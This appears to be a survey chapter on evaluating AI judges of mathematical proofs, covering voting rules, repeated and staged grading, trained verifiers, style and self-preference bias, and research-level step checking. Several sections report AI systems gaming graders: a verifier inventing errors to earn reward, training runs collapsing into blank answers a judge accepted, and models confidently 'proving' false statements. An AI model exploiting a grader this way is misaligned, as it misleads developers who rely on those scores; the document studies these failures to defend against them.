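The three judges unanimously passed 45 of the 659 bad proofs, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 63 bad proofs, including these 45, so the other two models caught fewer than a third of its false passes. The scoring scale may explain part of this overlap, because the judges could not give a score between 1 and 6.

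The majority vote passed more bad proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did alone. The other two judges had false pass rates of 18% and 28%, and together they could outvote the stricter DeepSeek. Requiring a unanimous vote removed 18 of DeepSeek's false passes but also rejected 12 good proofs that DeepSeek had passed. The net gain of 6 correct verdicts in 1,000 is small enough to be due to chance.

Unanimity also did not win when Grayzel checked it on the 600 proofs not used in the exploration. It had been predicted to agree with humans more often than any other rule, but it only tied. The trade-off did hold up, with unanimity again having the higher precision, 0.861 against 0.776. Its agreement with humans was also steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points over four runs on the 200-proof sample, compared with more than 2 points for the less stable single judges.

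The choice between unanimity and majority voting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on what share of the proofs are good. If only 3% of the proofs were good and the error rates stayed the same, about 26% of the proofs that passed unanimously would be good, compared with 15% of those that passed by majority. Someone collecting proofs to train a model should prefer unanimity, although both figures are too low without further checks. When looking for the rare correct proof of a hard problem, one may prefer the majority rule, because a false fail could discard the only correct proof.

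Split votes can also help identify which proofs an expert should grade. Of the 1,000 proofs, 108 got a pass from exactly two of the three judges, and 46 of those were good. If an expert graded these 108 and the unanimity rule decided the rest, agreement with the human labels would rise from 87.9% under unanimity alone to 92.5%. This assumes the expert always matches the labels, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller. But having an expert grade this 11% of the proofs would remove more errors than any choice of voting rule did.

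### Repeating one judge

The usual way to combine point scores is to take their mean or median. Ma and colleagues built ProofGrader, an ensemble that runs o3 five times on each ProofBench solution with a reference solution and marking scheme.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, on average | 0.981 | 75.5% | 0.509 |
| Best of the five runs | 0.944 | 77.1% | 0.540 |
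| Mean of five | 0.940 | 69.7% | 0.578 |
| Median of five | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.540 |

Taking the median of five scores lowered the average error by about 0.06 points but cost five times as much as a single score. The mean ranked proofs best but was least often within one point of the expert's score, because it produces fractions. For example, if the five scores are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 and the expert gives 6, the median of 5 is within one point and the mean of 4.6 is not.

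The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much further runs could reduce the error. The *root mean square error* (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.265 for one run and 1.169 for the mean of five. Averaging five runs should divide the random part of the squared error by five and leave the rest unchanged. On that basis, about 18% of the squared error in a single run was random and 82% was repeated in every run. Even an unlimited number of runs would only have lowered the root mean square error to about 1.14.

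Repetition helps more when the judge is inconsistent. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* compared judges' scores with human grades on 90 proofs. A single reading by the small model Nemotron-3.5-Lightning correlated with the human grades at only 0.56, while the mean of five readings reached 0.73. One reading by Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.77. Averaging Nemotron with two versions of Gemini reached 0.80, a gain that more readings by one model might not have produced.

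Some errors persist however many times the judge is run. The student models in that study sometimes failed to finish a proof and instead copied the problem over and over for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave these texts 7 out of 7 on all five readings and praised a complete proof that they did not contain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 0.

The 90 calibration proofs had included no such text, so the good correlation on them didn't reveal the problem. The researchers added a rule that uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro's score when Nemotron gives the highest score and the three scores span at least 4 points. The rule lowered the correlation on the 90 proofs from 0.80 to 0.77. They accepted the drop because those proofs didn't contain the failure the rule was meant to catch.

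### Grading in stages

It seems reasonable to have a judge find the errors before choosing a score. Ma and colleagues tested this by asking the judge for a correct-or-incorrect verdict and a list of errors, then passing both to a second call for a score from 0 to 7.

| Judge | Error with one stage | Error with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.065 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.245 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.299 |

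The procedure helped the two weaker judges and hurt o3. Bias may explain much of this, as it did for strict instructions. o4-mini had been scoring proofs 0.76 points too high, and the two-stage version cut that to 0.32, while o3 had not been scoring too high. For o4-mini, a single call with strict instructions costs less and had an error of 1.27, almost as low as the two-stage version's, so it would make sense to try that first.

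Asking a judge to criticise its own grade helped even less. In a three-stage version, the judge graded the proof, reflected on its assessment and then gave a final score. o3's error fell from 1.107 to 1.055 after the reflection and was 1.058 after the final score. o4-mini's error rose slightly.

### Making the judge defend every grade

MABGrader, which Ospanov and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is based on the idea that assessing a proposed grade is easier than thinking of one. A model writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model, with a new prompt, then rates how fair a grade and its justification are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program converts this rating to a number from 0 to 1.

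The ratings vary from one check to the next, so the program has to decide which grades to check again. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. MABGrader checks every grade once. After that, it always checks the grade with the highest value of

average rating so far + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current round and N is how often the program has checked that grade. The second term is larger for grades with few checks, so a grade that got one unlucky rating can have another chance.

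For example, suppose after the first eight rounds a grade of 3 has the best rating, 0.75, and a grade of 5 has 0.50. The program checks 3 again in round 9, and this time the rating is 0.50. In round 10, the value for 3 is 0.625 + 0.38 ≈ 1.00 and the value for 5 is 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04, so the program checks 5 next. Grades with poor ratings get few further checks.

Ospanov and colleagues compared this with majority votes over 16 readings on 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa with the human grades, using the best of three voting prompts for each model.

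| Model | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

MABGrader greatly improved the three weaker judges but not the one that did best under majority voting. Much of the improvement may again come from reduced bias. Under majority voting with any of the three prompts, Gemini scored proofs at least 1.3 points too high, and MABGrader reduced this excess to 0.34 points.

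The voting baseline was also at a disadvantage because Ospanov and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1. This leaves little randomness in the output, so the 16 readings were probably nearly identical. A comparison with more varied readings, or with several prompts as in the 12-reading ensemble, would be a harder test. The method also needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme, which restricts it mostly to competitions and coursework.

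### One error is enough, if it is real

*Pessimistic verification* takes unanimity further. The AI judge reads the proof several times, looking for errors, and the proof fails if any reading finds one. This suits mathematics because one false step can invalidate an otherwise sound argument, and a reading that finds no errors is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

When a proof must pass every reading, false alarms add up. If each reading wrongly fails 10% of good proofs, and these mistakes are independent, only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of good proofs pass all eight readings. Confirming each reported error before counting it reduces this loss. If a second check dismisses nine out of ten false alarms, each reading wrongly fails only 1% of good proofs, and 92% pass all eight.

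The second check has to compare the judge's specific objection with the proof. Confirming such an objection usually takes less work than searching a whole proof for flaws. A judge that objects to argument (b) can cite the counterexample 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, but a judge that objects to argument (a) has no such counterexample.

### Training a judge, and a second judge to check it

Developers can also train a judge on expert grades. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 proofs from their corpus and rewarded it for matching the human verdict. With a majority vote over five readings, its accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Putnam proofs, which were unlike almost all of its training data, it rose only from 72.4% to 77.0%, so most of the gain was specific to the kind of proof it had trained on.

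Rewarding correct verdicts has another weakness: a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trains one model to grade proofs and a second to check its criticisms. The training works as follows:

1. Experts score a set of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
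2. The first model, the *verifier*, reads a proof, lists its problems and predicts the score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
3. This reward leaves a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, the verifier can earn the full reward by predicting 0.5 and inventing an error to justify it.
4. Experts therefore also rate a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek uses these ratings to train the second model, the *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score.
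5. DeepSeek then trains the verifier again and multiplies its reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A correct score with an invented error now earns little or nothing.

The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. These ratings would not reveal false criticisms that the meta-verifier tends to accept.

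DeepSeek also used the pair to label new proofs without experts. The verifier reads each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reading that reports a problem. If enough of the lowest-scoring readings pass this check, the proof gets that lowest score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a perfect score of 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped from the training set. This method, pessimistic verification with confirmation, replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. A flawed proof still gets a 1 if the verifier misses the flaw in every reading, and the next verifier is then trained on that wrong label.

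### Choosing the best of several proofs

A developer may want the best of several attempts at a problem rather than a grade for each. A pass/fail judge is poorly suited to this because it cannot rank the proofs it passes. Suppose a model writes eight proofs, two of which are good. If the lenient judge grades all eight and the developer picks at random among those it passes, the chosen proof is good about 66% of the time. Picking at random from all eight gives 25%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

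Two studies disagree about whether scoring or pairwise comparison works better. In one, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and then choose among them. On 60 hard problems, a single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by a pass/fail verdict or a score from 0 to 7 raised this to about 36%, and choosing by pairwise comparison raised it to as much as 47%. The scoring methods stopped improving after about five proofs per problem, while pairwise comparison kept improving with more.

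The best method tested compared every pair of proofs and rated the proofs with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes 28 comparisons for eight proofs. A knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons, scored only about 3 points lower.

Ma and colleagues got the opposite result with 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems, all scored by human experts. Always choosing the best proof for each problem would have given an average score of 4.62 out of 7. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14, and those a pass/fail judge chose averaged 2.48. ProofGrader also did better than a knockout tournament and a comparison of all pairs.

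The likely reason is the marking scheme. Without one, a judge has to decide what a 3 or a 5 means for each problem, and its scores for similar proofs may be tied or in the wrong order. A second proof gives the judge something to compare with, so it may detect that one proof omits a case the other handles. A marking scheme allows the same kind of comparison for every proof, because it lists what a complete argument needs. Consistent with this, o3 was much worse at selecting proofs when it scored them without a reference solution or scheme.

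ProofGrader also had the advantage of grading each proof five times, and Ma and colleagues do not say whether their pairwise judges were given the marking scheme. Their result may therefore be due more to the scheme than to scoring. A fair test would give both methods the same scheme and the same number of calls. For now, it makes sense to score proofs when a good marking scheme exists and to compare them in pairs when one doesn't. Either way, the winner needs a separate check for correctness, since all of the attempts may be wrong.

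### Keep the judge fixed

Changing the judge partway through a project can raise scores even if the proofs haven't improved. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (October 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same proofs 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study's training method raised a model's average proof score by 0.18 points, from 0.97 to 1.15. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had graded the proofs from before training and Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded those from after, the change of judge alone would have added almost twice that gain.

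Subtracting 0.34 would not correct for this, because Gemini 2.5 gave weak proofs higher grades than Gemini 3.1 did but was less likely to award a 7. It would therefore overrate a weak model and might underrate a strong one. The human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1's, so a newer judge may well be worth adopting, but it then has to regrade every proof in the comparison, including the old ones.

A judge's behavior can also change while the model's name stays the same. Grayzel used the open-weight models through a service that sent requests to a changing set of providers, which may account for some of the variation between runs. Choosing one provider and recording it with every grade removes that source of variation.

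### A checklist for validating a judge

1. Decide what counts as a pass and whether a false pass or a false fail does more harm. This determines the voting rule.
2. Have experts grade proofs of the kind that the judge will read, by the same models or students and in the same fields. Estimating a false pass rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 bad proofs, and more if many of them are attempts at the same problem.
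3. Set some of these proofs aside before tuning prompts or voting thresholds, and test the final judge only on those.
4. Add blank answers, copies of the problem and proofs of a different statement. A judge that passes any of these needs a separate filter.
5. Measure the false pass and false fail rates separately for each field and for each model that wrote the proofs.
6. Compare the judge with one reading by a cheap model and with a rule that fails everything. Drop any extra stage or vote that doesn't improve on the simpler version.
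7. Run the judge at least three times on the same proofs and record how much the results vary.
8. Read the bad proofs that every run passed. More runs will not catch them, but a different model, a new prompt or a line in the marking scheme might.
9. Record the model version, provider, reasoning setting, prompt and marking schemes. Repeat the test whenever one of them changes.
10. Once the judge is in use, have experts regularly grade a random sample of both the proofs it passes and the proofs it fails.

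## When polished writing hides a wrong proof

Some incorrect proofs that an AI judge accepts on every run are well written. They define their terms, divide the argument into lemmas and end with a confident conclusion, but one of the lemmas is false. Researchers have documented many such cases, but few experiments have tested whether the good writing makes the judge miss the error.

### Why good writing misleads

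When people write proofs, good writing is a reasonable sign of a good argument. A student who states the right lemmas in the right order has usually understood the problem, and one who is lost tends to write something disorganised or nothing.

AI models can produce text that looks like a finished proof whether or not the argument works, and in 2025 their incorrect solutions rarely included a warning. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus. Only 114 of them, fewer than 7%, included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of these statements came from o3, and even o3 produced a wrong proof more often than such a statement. The models were prompted for full solutions, which may have made these statements less common.

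Some newer models flag uncertain answers much more often. On the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented every one as a guess.

### What over-scored proofs look like

ProofGrader, a judge that takes the median score from five o3 readings, scored 10.8% of the ProofBench solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five readings differed from the expert score by 2 or more points.

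Some of the over-scored proofs closely followed the structure of the marking scheme but relied on a false central claim. In a solution to a 2025 problem from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO), o3 did several calculations correctly but then rewrote a key condition incorrectly, so that a range of values seemed to satisfy it when they did not.

Other wrong proofs used elaborate constructions. For a 2023 APMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an argument around "height functions" but never checked that certain paths do not cross, which the proof depends on. ProofGrader gave credit for the overall design without checking whether the argument worked.

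ProofGrader also treated some fatal errors as missing explanations. DeepSeek-R1 based a solution on the claim that an expression is never negative. The claim has simple counterexamples, so no added explanation could fix it, but the proof still got partial credit.

Untidy writing sometimes led ProofGrader to underrate a proof. DeepSeek-R1 began another APMO solution with wrong equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. Human graders graded only the final argument, while ProofGrader also penalised the false start. In a geometry solution, o3 mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader treated everything after it as unproved.

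A reference solution and a marking scheme are the best-tested defence against over-scoring. On one 2022 Putnam problem, o3 without these documents called a proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Across ProofBench, the documents reduced o3's average bias from +0.92 points to almost zero, so they did not make it too harsh overall. However, ProofGrader, which has both documents, still under-scored about one proof in eight. Ma and colleagues do not convert these errors into a false fail rate.

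They also found that 16 of the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the documents differed most combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error. This is not strong evidence that presentation fools the judge, because there is no matching count for the other proofs. Three strong models wrote all the proofs in ProofBench, so perhaps 80% of all its bad proofs are equally polished.

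### A missing assumption in graph theory

In one QEDBench example, the judge objected to the wrong thing. A *plane graph* is a network of points and edges drawn so that no edges cross. The edges divide the plane into regions called faces, including the one outside the drawing. The *plane dual* has one point for each face of the original and one edge crossing each original edge. The task was to define and construct the dual, which by definition must also have as many faces as the original has points.

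This works only if the original graph is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, form a graph with 6 points, 6 edges and 3 faces (the two interiors and the outside). The dual has 3 points and 6 edges, so by Euler's formula for connected plane graphs, points − edges + faces = 2, it has 5 faces, one too few to match the original graph's 6 points.

The expert noticed that the solution never used connectedness and gave it 0.5. GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.75. Its explanation was positive about the setup and listed only one flaw, that the text stopped before the proof was complete. Both scores are below the pass mark of 0.9, so they count as agreement in pass/fail statistics. But completing the proof would fix the one flaw the judge listed and still leave the proof wrong.

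Gonzalez and colleagues report a similar case, in which the main step of a solution was a false bound on the number of connected sets in a graph. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave the solution 0.75, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5. None of their explanations mentioned the false bound.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges reward the look of a proof. In their most striking example, a solution restates the theorem, announces that it will prove both directions and breaks off mid-word. It contains no argument, yet five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75, while experts gave such fragments 0. These scores show that judges give credit for framing. Their explanations are weaker evidence, because the judges wrote them after choosing a score and may have been rationalising.

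Software can catch many unfinished proofs before grading by checking whether the model reached its output limit. This check should wrongly fail few proofs, since an unfinished proof rarely deserves a pass, but Gonzalez and colleagues did not test it.

### Does the polish cause the mistake?

A judge that misses an error in a fluent proof might have missed it in a clumsy one too, because the mathematics was too hard. Comparing polished proofs with rough ones does not show whether style caused the miss, since a stronger model may write both better prose and subtler errors. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, faces the same problem, because research papers that differ in style also differ in content and quality. It therefore rewrites the same paper in different styles, checks that the content has not changed, and compares the reviews.

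The same could be done with proofs. Here is argument (b) in more formal dress:

"Lemma 1. Of any four consecutive integers, at least one is even. Lemma 2. Of any four consecutive integers, one is a multiple of 4. Theorem. By Lemmas 1 and 2, the product is divisible by 2 × 4 = 8."

Both lemmas are true, but the last step is still invalid. An experimenter could give a judge plain and formal versions of many flawed and correct proofs. If formal writing raised the pass rate only for flawed proofs, it would be hiding errors. If it raised the pass rate for both, the judge would be more generous to formal writing in general, and a higher pass mark might correct for much of that.

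Experiments of this kind on complete proofs are scarce. The nearest ones used other material:

- *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the style of answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing while keeping their correctness the same. Two open-weight models graded them from 1 to 10 with instructions to ignore style. In essays, informal language cost an average of 1.90 points with one model and 1.20 with the other. The size of the effect depended on the subject, so the essay figures do not apply to proofs.
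- *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured whether judges preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose. The preference was strongest in technical subjects, including mathematics, but there were only ten questions per subject. Headings may also make a technical answer easier to follow, in which case some of the preference is justified.
- Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe an experiment in which a model trained against a judge of individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing preserved the reasoning, that part of the gain had come from wording.

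Gupta and Joshi also report that irrelevant text can sway some judges. Style therefore probably affects some judges' scores for proofs, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) ran three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found the same argument more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. They suggest that reputation matters only when readers are already unsure whether the argument works. Graders of long proofs are often unsure, although rating an argument as persuasive is not the same as passing it. Hiding the author's name removes this influence without giving graders a new reason to reject a good proof.

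### Planting errors in correct proofs

In Trojan-Bench (October 2026), Ospanov and colleagues changed the mathematics of proofs while keeping the writing close to that of a correct proof, the reverse of a style experiment. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and matched the parts of each solution to lines of its marking scheme. They then drew a target score at random and introduced errors that should lower the score to that target.

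The resulting 48 solutions contain 71 recorded errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation slips and 6 incomplete justifications. The two experts who graded them had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 but differed by 3 points or more on about three solutions, so even experts did not always agree on how many points to deduct for a planted error.

The study lists 20 AI judges, because four of its 16 models appear both with and without extended reasoning. When the judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in reasoning mode had the highest average kappa for a single reading, 0.63. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode had 0.61 and GPT-5 had 0.56. GPT-4o had 0.06 and scored the solutions 3.1 points too high on average, about as bad as giving every solution full marks. Eighteen of the 20 judges scored too high on average. Without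 extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa fell to 0.23 and its scores went from 0.6 points too low to 2.1 points too high.

Fourteen of the judges also graded the solutions without the two documents. The table shows six of them.

| Judge | Kappa without documents | Kappa with both | Bias without documents | Bias with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
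| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.37 | 0.47 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

The documents improved kappa for ten of the fourteen judges but raised the average scores of thirteen. On ProofBench, the same two documents lowered the average scores of all six models that Ma and colleagues compared. The results probably differ because a Trojan-Bench solution is an edited copy of the reference solution, so most of it matches. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme also leads smaller models to award most of the points on every line. A reference solution therefore seems to work well for catching errors when a model's reasoning went wrong, but less well when a proof imitates the reference, such as one by a student who half remembers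 a published solution.

Withholding the documents is not a good remedy, because without them most judges agreed less with the experts and many became too harsh. Another option is to train the judge on planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 200 more flawed solutions and trained Qwen3.5-27B on them. When the model graded solutions made in the same way and had both documents, its kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.47 and its excess generosity fell from 1.54 points to 0.77. Without the documents, its kappa after training was still only 0.06. They do not report how many good proofs the trained judge rejects.

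### Asking for a proof of something false

Planting errors takes expert time. Asking a model to prove a false statement takes less, and any proof it produces is certain to be wrong. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) uses competition theorems that a language model changed into plausible but false statements, each checked by an expert. The ideal response disproves the statement and reconstructs the original theorem. *BrokenMath* also tested several ways to stop models from accepting the false statements. Some helped, but none eliminated the problem.

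BrokenArXiv, the 2026 successor from the same group, originally used altered versions of true statements from recent papers. Since August it has used claims that a recent paper refutes, such as disproved conjectures, so mathematicians might have believed them. One item is to prove that, in some nonabelian group of odd order, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17.

In the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Gemini averaged about 1.2 points out of 3. A response that admits it has no proof or rejects the statement normally gets at least 2 points, so at least 40% of Gemini's responses scored 0 or 1. Nearly all of these would have claimed to prove the false statement or changed it without saying so. Graders still cannot treat a confident tone as evidence that a proof is correct,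 even when the model ranks near the top on final answers.

Every statement in BrokenArXiv is false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Developers who train a model to do well on it should also test the model on true statements, to check whether it has started rejecting those too.

The bluffs in these benchmarks could also test judges, since any proof that a judge passes is a false pass. However, a judge might reject a bluff because it recognises the statement as false, without reading the proof. That would not show whether the judge can find a bad step in a proof of a true theorem, which argument (b) requires.

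### Judges and their own proofs

A model's own proofs are written in the style it would choose itself. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models compared judged their own proofs less accurately than the others'. However, the four wrote an average of at most 73 of the test proofs each, so a judge's accuracy on any one model's proofs has a margin of error of about 9 points. Lower accuracy also does not show leniency, because a judge can err by rejecting correct proofs.

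ProofBench does show the direction of the errors. The table gives each judge's average bias on each model's proofs, in points out of 7. All three judges had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Judge | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

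Ma and colleagues conclude that Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 favour their own proofs and that o3 does not. But all three judges were too generous to Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's +1.42 is partly due to the proofs. A fairer comparison allows for how generous each judge is and for how generously judges in general score each model's proofs:

expected bias = judge's average + proof writer's average − overall average

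For Gemini grading itself, this gives an expected bias of 0.59 + 0.90 − 0.43 = 1.06 points. Its actual bias was 0.36 points higher. The excess was 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.18 for o3. On this calculation, all three models were slightly lenient towards their own work, even o3, which scored its own proofs lower than the experts did. With only three models, the estimate is rough.

Neither study shows whether a model grades its own proofs generously because it favours its own style or because it repeats its own mathematical mistakes. Rewriting its proofs in another model's style would help to separate these explanations. Using a different judge reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Replacing Gemini with o3 for Gemini's proofs would have lowered the bias from +1.42 to +0.31. The scores would still have been slightly generous on average, but the study gives no false fail rates for this switch.

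### What happens when a judge's verdict becomes the goal

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a developer uses its verdicts to select proofs. Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a problem it cannot solve, and the developer keeps any that pass. If the judge has a false pass rate of 20% and its mistakes are independent, at least one bad proof passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%, or 97% with 16 attempts. In the ProofBench selection experiment, some methods that compared proofs in pairs began to choose worse proofs as the number of candidates grew, though ProofGrader did not.

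Training goes further, because the model learns to write more of whatever passes. In a common method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each problem and the judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The method then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes responses with a high advantage more likely. Suppose a bad proof fools the judge. If it is the only one of eight responses to pass, its advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.6. If six good proofs also pass, its advantage is only (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ 0.4. A false pass on a hard problem therefore has about seven times the influence of one on an easy problem.

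The model must also produce the flawed response in the first place. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) looked for 14 families of responses that might exploit a judge and found only 19 examples among 174,760 responses by an untrained model. The study therefore measures, before training, both how often the judge accepts responses from each family and how often the model produces them. Testing the judge alone would not show which of its weaknesses the model is likely to find.

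Grading mistakes do much less harm in training when the model cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Egashira and colleagues gave a checker for arithmetic tasks a flaw that the model could learn to exploit. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this drop in accuracy, because the model did not learn to exploit it.

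Judges can fail in the same way without a planted flaw. When Li and colleagues used an AI judge to train models on mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted. The judges in these experiments scored answers rather than full proofs, but a proof judge with exploitable errors would give models the same incentive to exploit them.

Training against a more accurate judge helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions against one of two judges and had a panel of other judges score the responses independently. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time. Its rewards rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the model was still improving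 at the end of training, although the panel rejected some of the features that this judge had begun to reward. Developers can stop training when such a panel's scores no longer rise with the judge's.

A judge can also become less accurate as the model it grades improves. In one study in the survey, a judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A false pass rate measured before training may therefore be far below the rate at the end of training.

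Another defence is a judge that returns only a score. Huang and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit a judge that wrote out its reasoning, but not one that only classified answers. Such judges can be very strict. El Mansouri and colleagues found that the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Under simple assumptions, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

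1 − false pass rate − false fail rate

which is about 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM. For comparison, Cai and colleagues measured a language-model judge with a false pass rate of 33.6% and a false fail rate of 16.2%, which gives 0.50. The strict model therefore looks slightly better for training, although the two sets of responses were different. The formula also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, whereas false passes did more harm than false fails in an experiment by Rad and colleagues on writing code, even though the models had no way to exploit the errors.

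Strict judges reject correct proofs mainly on hard problems. The judge that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who makes a judge stricter to stop a model from exploiting it should therefore have experts read some of the proofs the judge rejects on the hardest problems, where correct proofs are rare and the model can learn the most from each one.

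## Grading research proofs without a known solution

An olympiad grader has a reference solution, a marking scheme and many other attempts at the same problem, but the referee of a new theorem may have only the manuscript and few people to ask for help. According to *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), only a few experts may be able to follow the details of an argument that spans hundreds of papers. Authors also leave out what specialists in their field take for granted, so an outsider can easily mistake a convention for a gap. If an AI system has made many attempts at an open problem, most of them may be wrong.

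Partial credit is of little use for research proofs. Readers want to know whether the proof is sound and, if it isn't, which step fails and whether the author can repair it.

### Checking one step at a time

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026), Yifeng Sun makes an AI judge write out the details that the author skipped. If the judge can't do this for some step, the step is suspect. The procedure works as follows:

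1. The judge splits the proof into the smallest steps that draw a conclusion. Every mathematical sentence must appear word for word in at least one step, so the judge can't drop an awkward one. Each step starts as *open*.
2. The judge rewrites a step in full, keeping the author's conclusion and route. It may not substitute a different argument.
3. It lists what the step relies on in three groups: statements from the proof itself, results from elsewhere, and routine algebra or logic. An assumption that the author made for one case lapses when that case ends.
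4. For each outside result, the judge writes down the exact statement, gives a proof or a precise source, and explains why the result applies. Looking standard is not enough.
5. The judge marks the step *verified* if nothing is missing. It marks the step *flawed* only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. A step that is merely hard to fill in stays open, and the judge may split it further.
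6. A separate prompt then re-examines the reported flaw. If the objection is only about wording or an unstated convention, the step becomes open again. If the flaw is real, the proof fails.
7. The proof passes once every step is verified. It fails if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

The ban on substitute arguments is meant to stop judges from repairing a proof and then passing it, as Naik and colleagues observed them doing. For argument (b), the judge would have to write down the false rule that the author actually relied on, that a product is divisible by 8 if one factor is even and one is a multiple of 4.

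### A test on 21 research proofs

Sun tested the procedure on 21 machine-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI. Mathematicians had accepted 11 of the proofs and found fatal errors in the other 10. To be marked correct on an invalid proof, a judge had to reject it and identify a step that was actually wrong. The table gives averages over three runs with GPT-5.4 or the version of it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

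| Method | Valid proofs passed, out of 11 | Invalid proofs failed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex judges the whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex judges one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Step-level verification | 8.0 | 10.0 |

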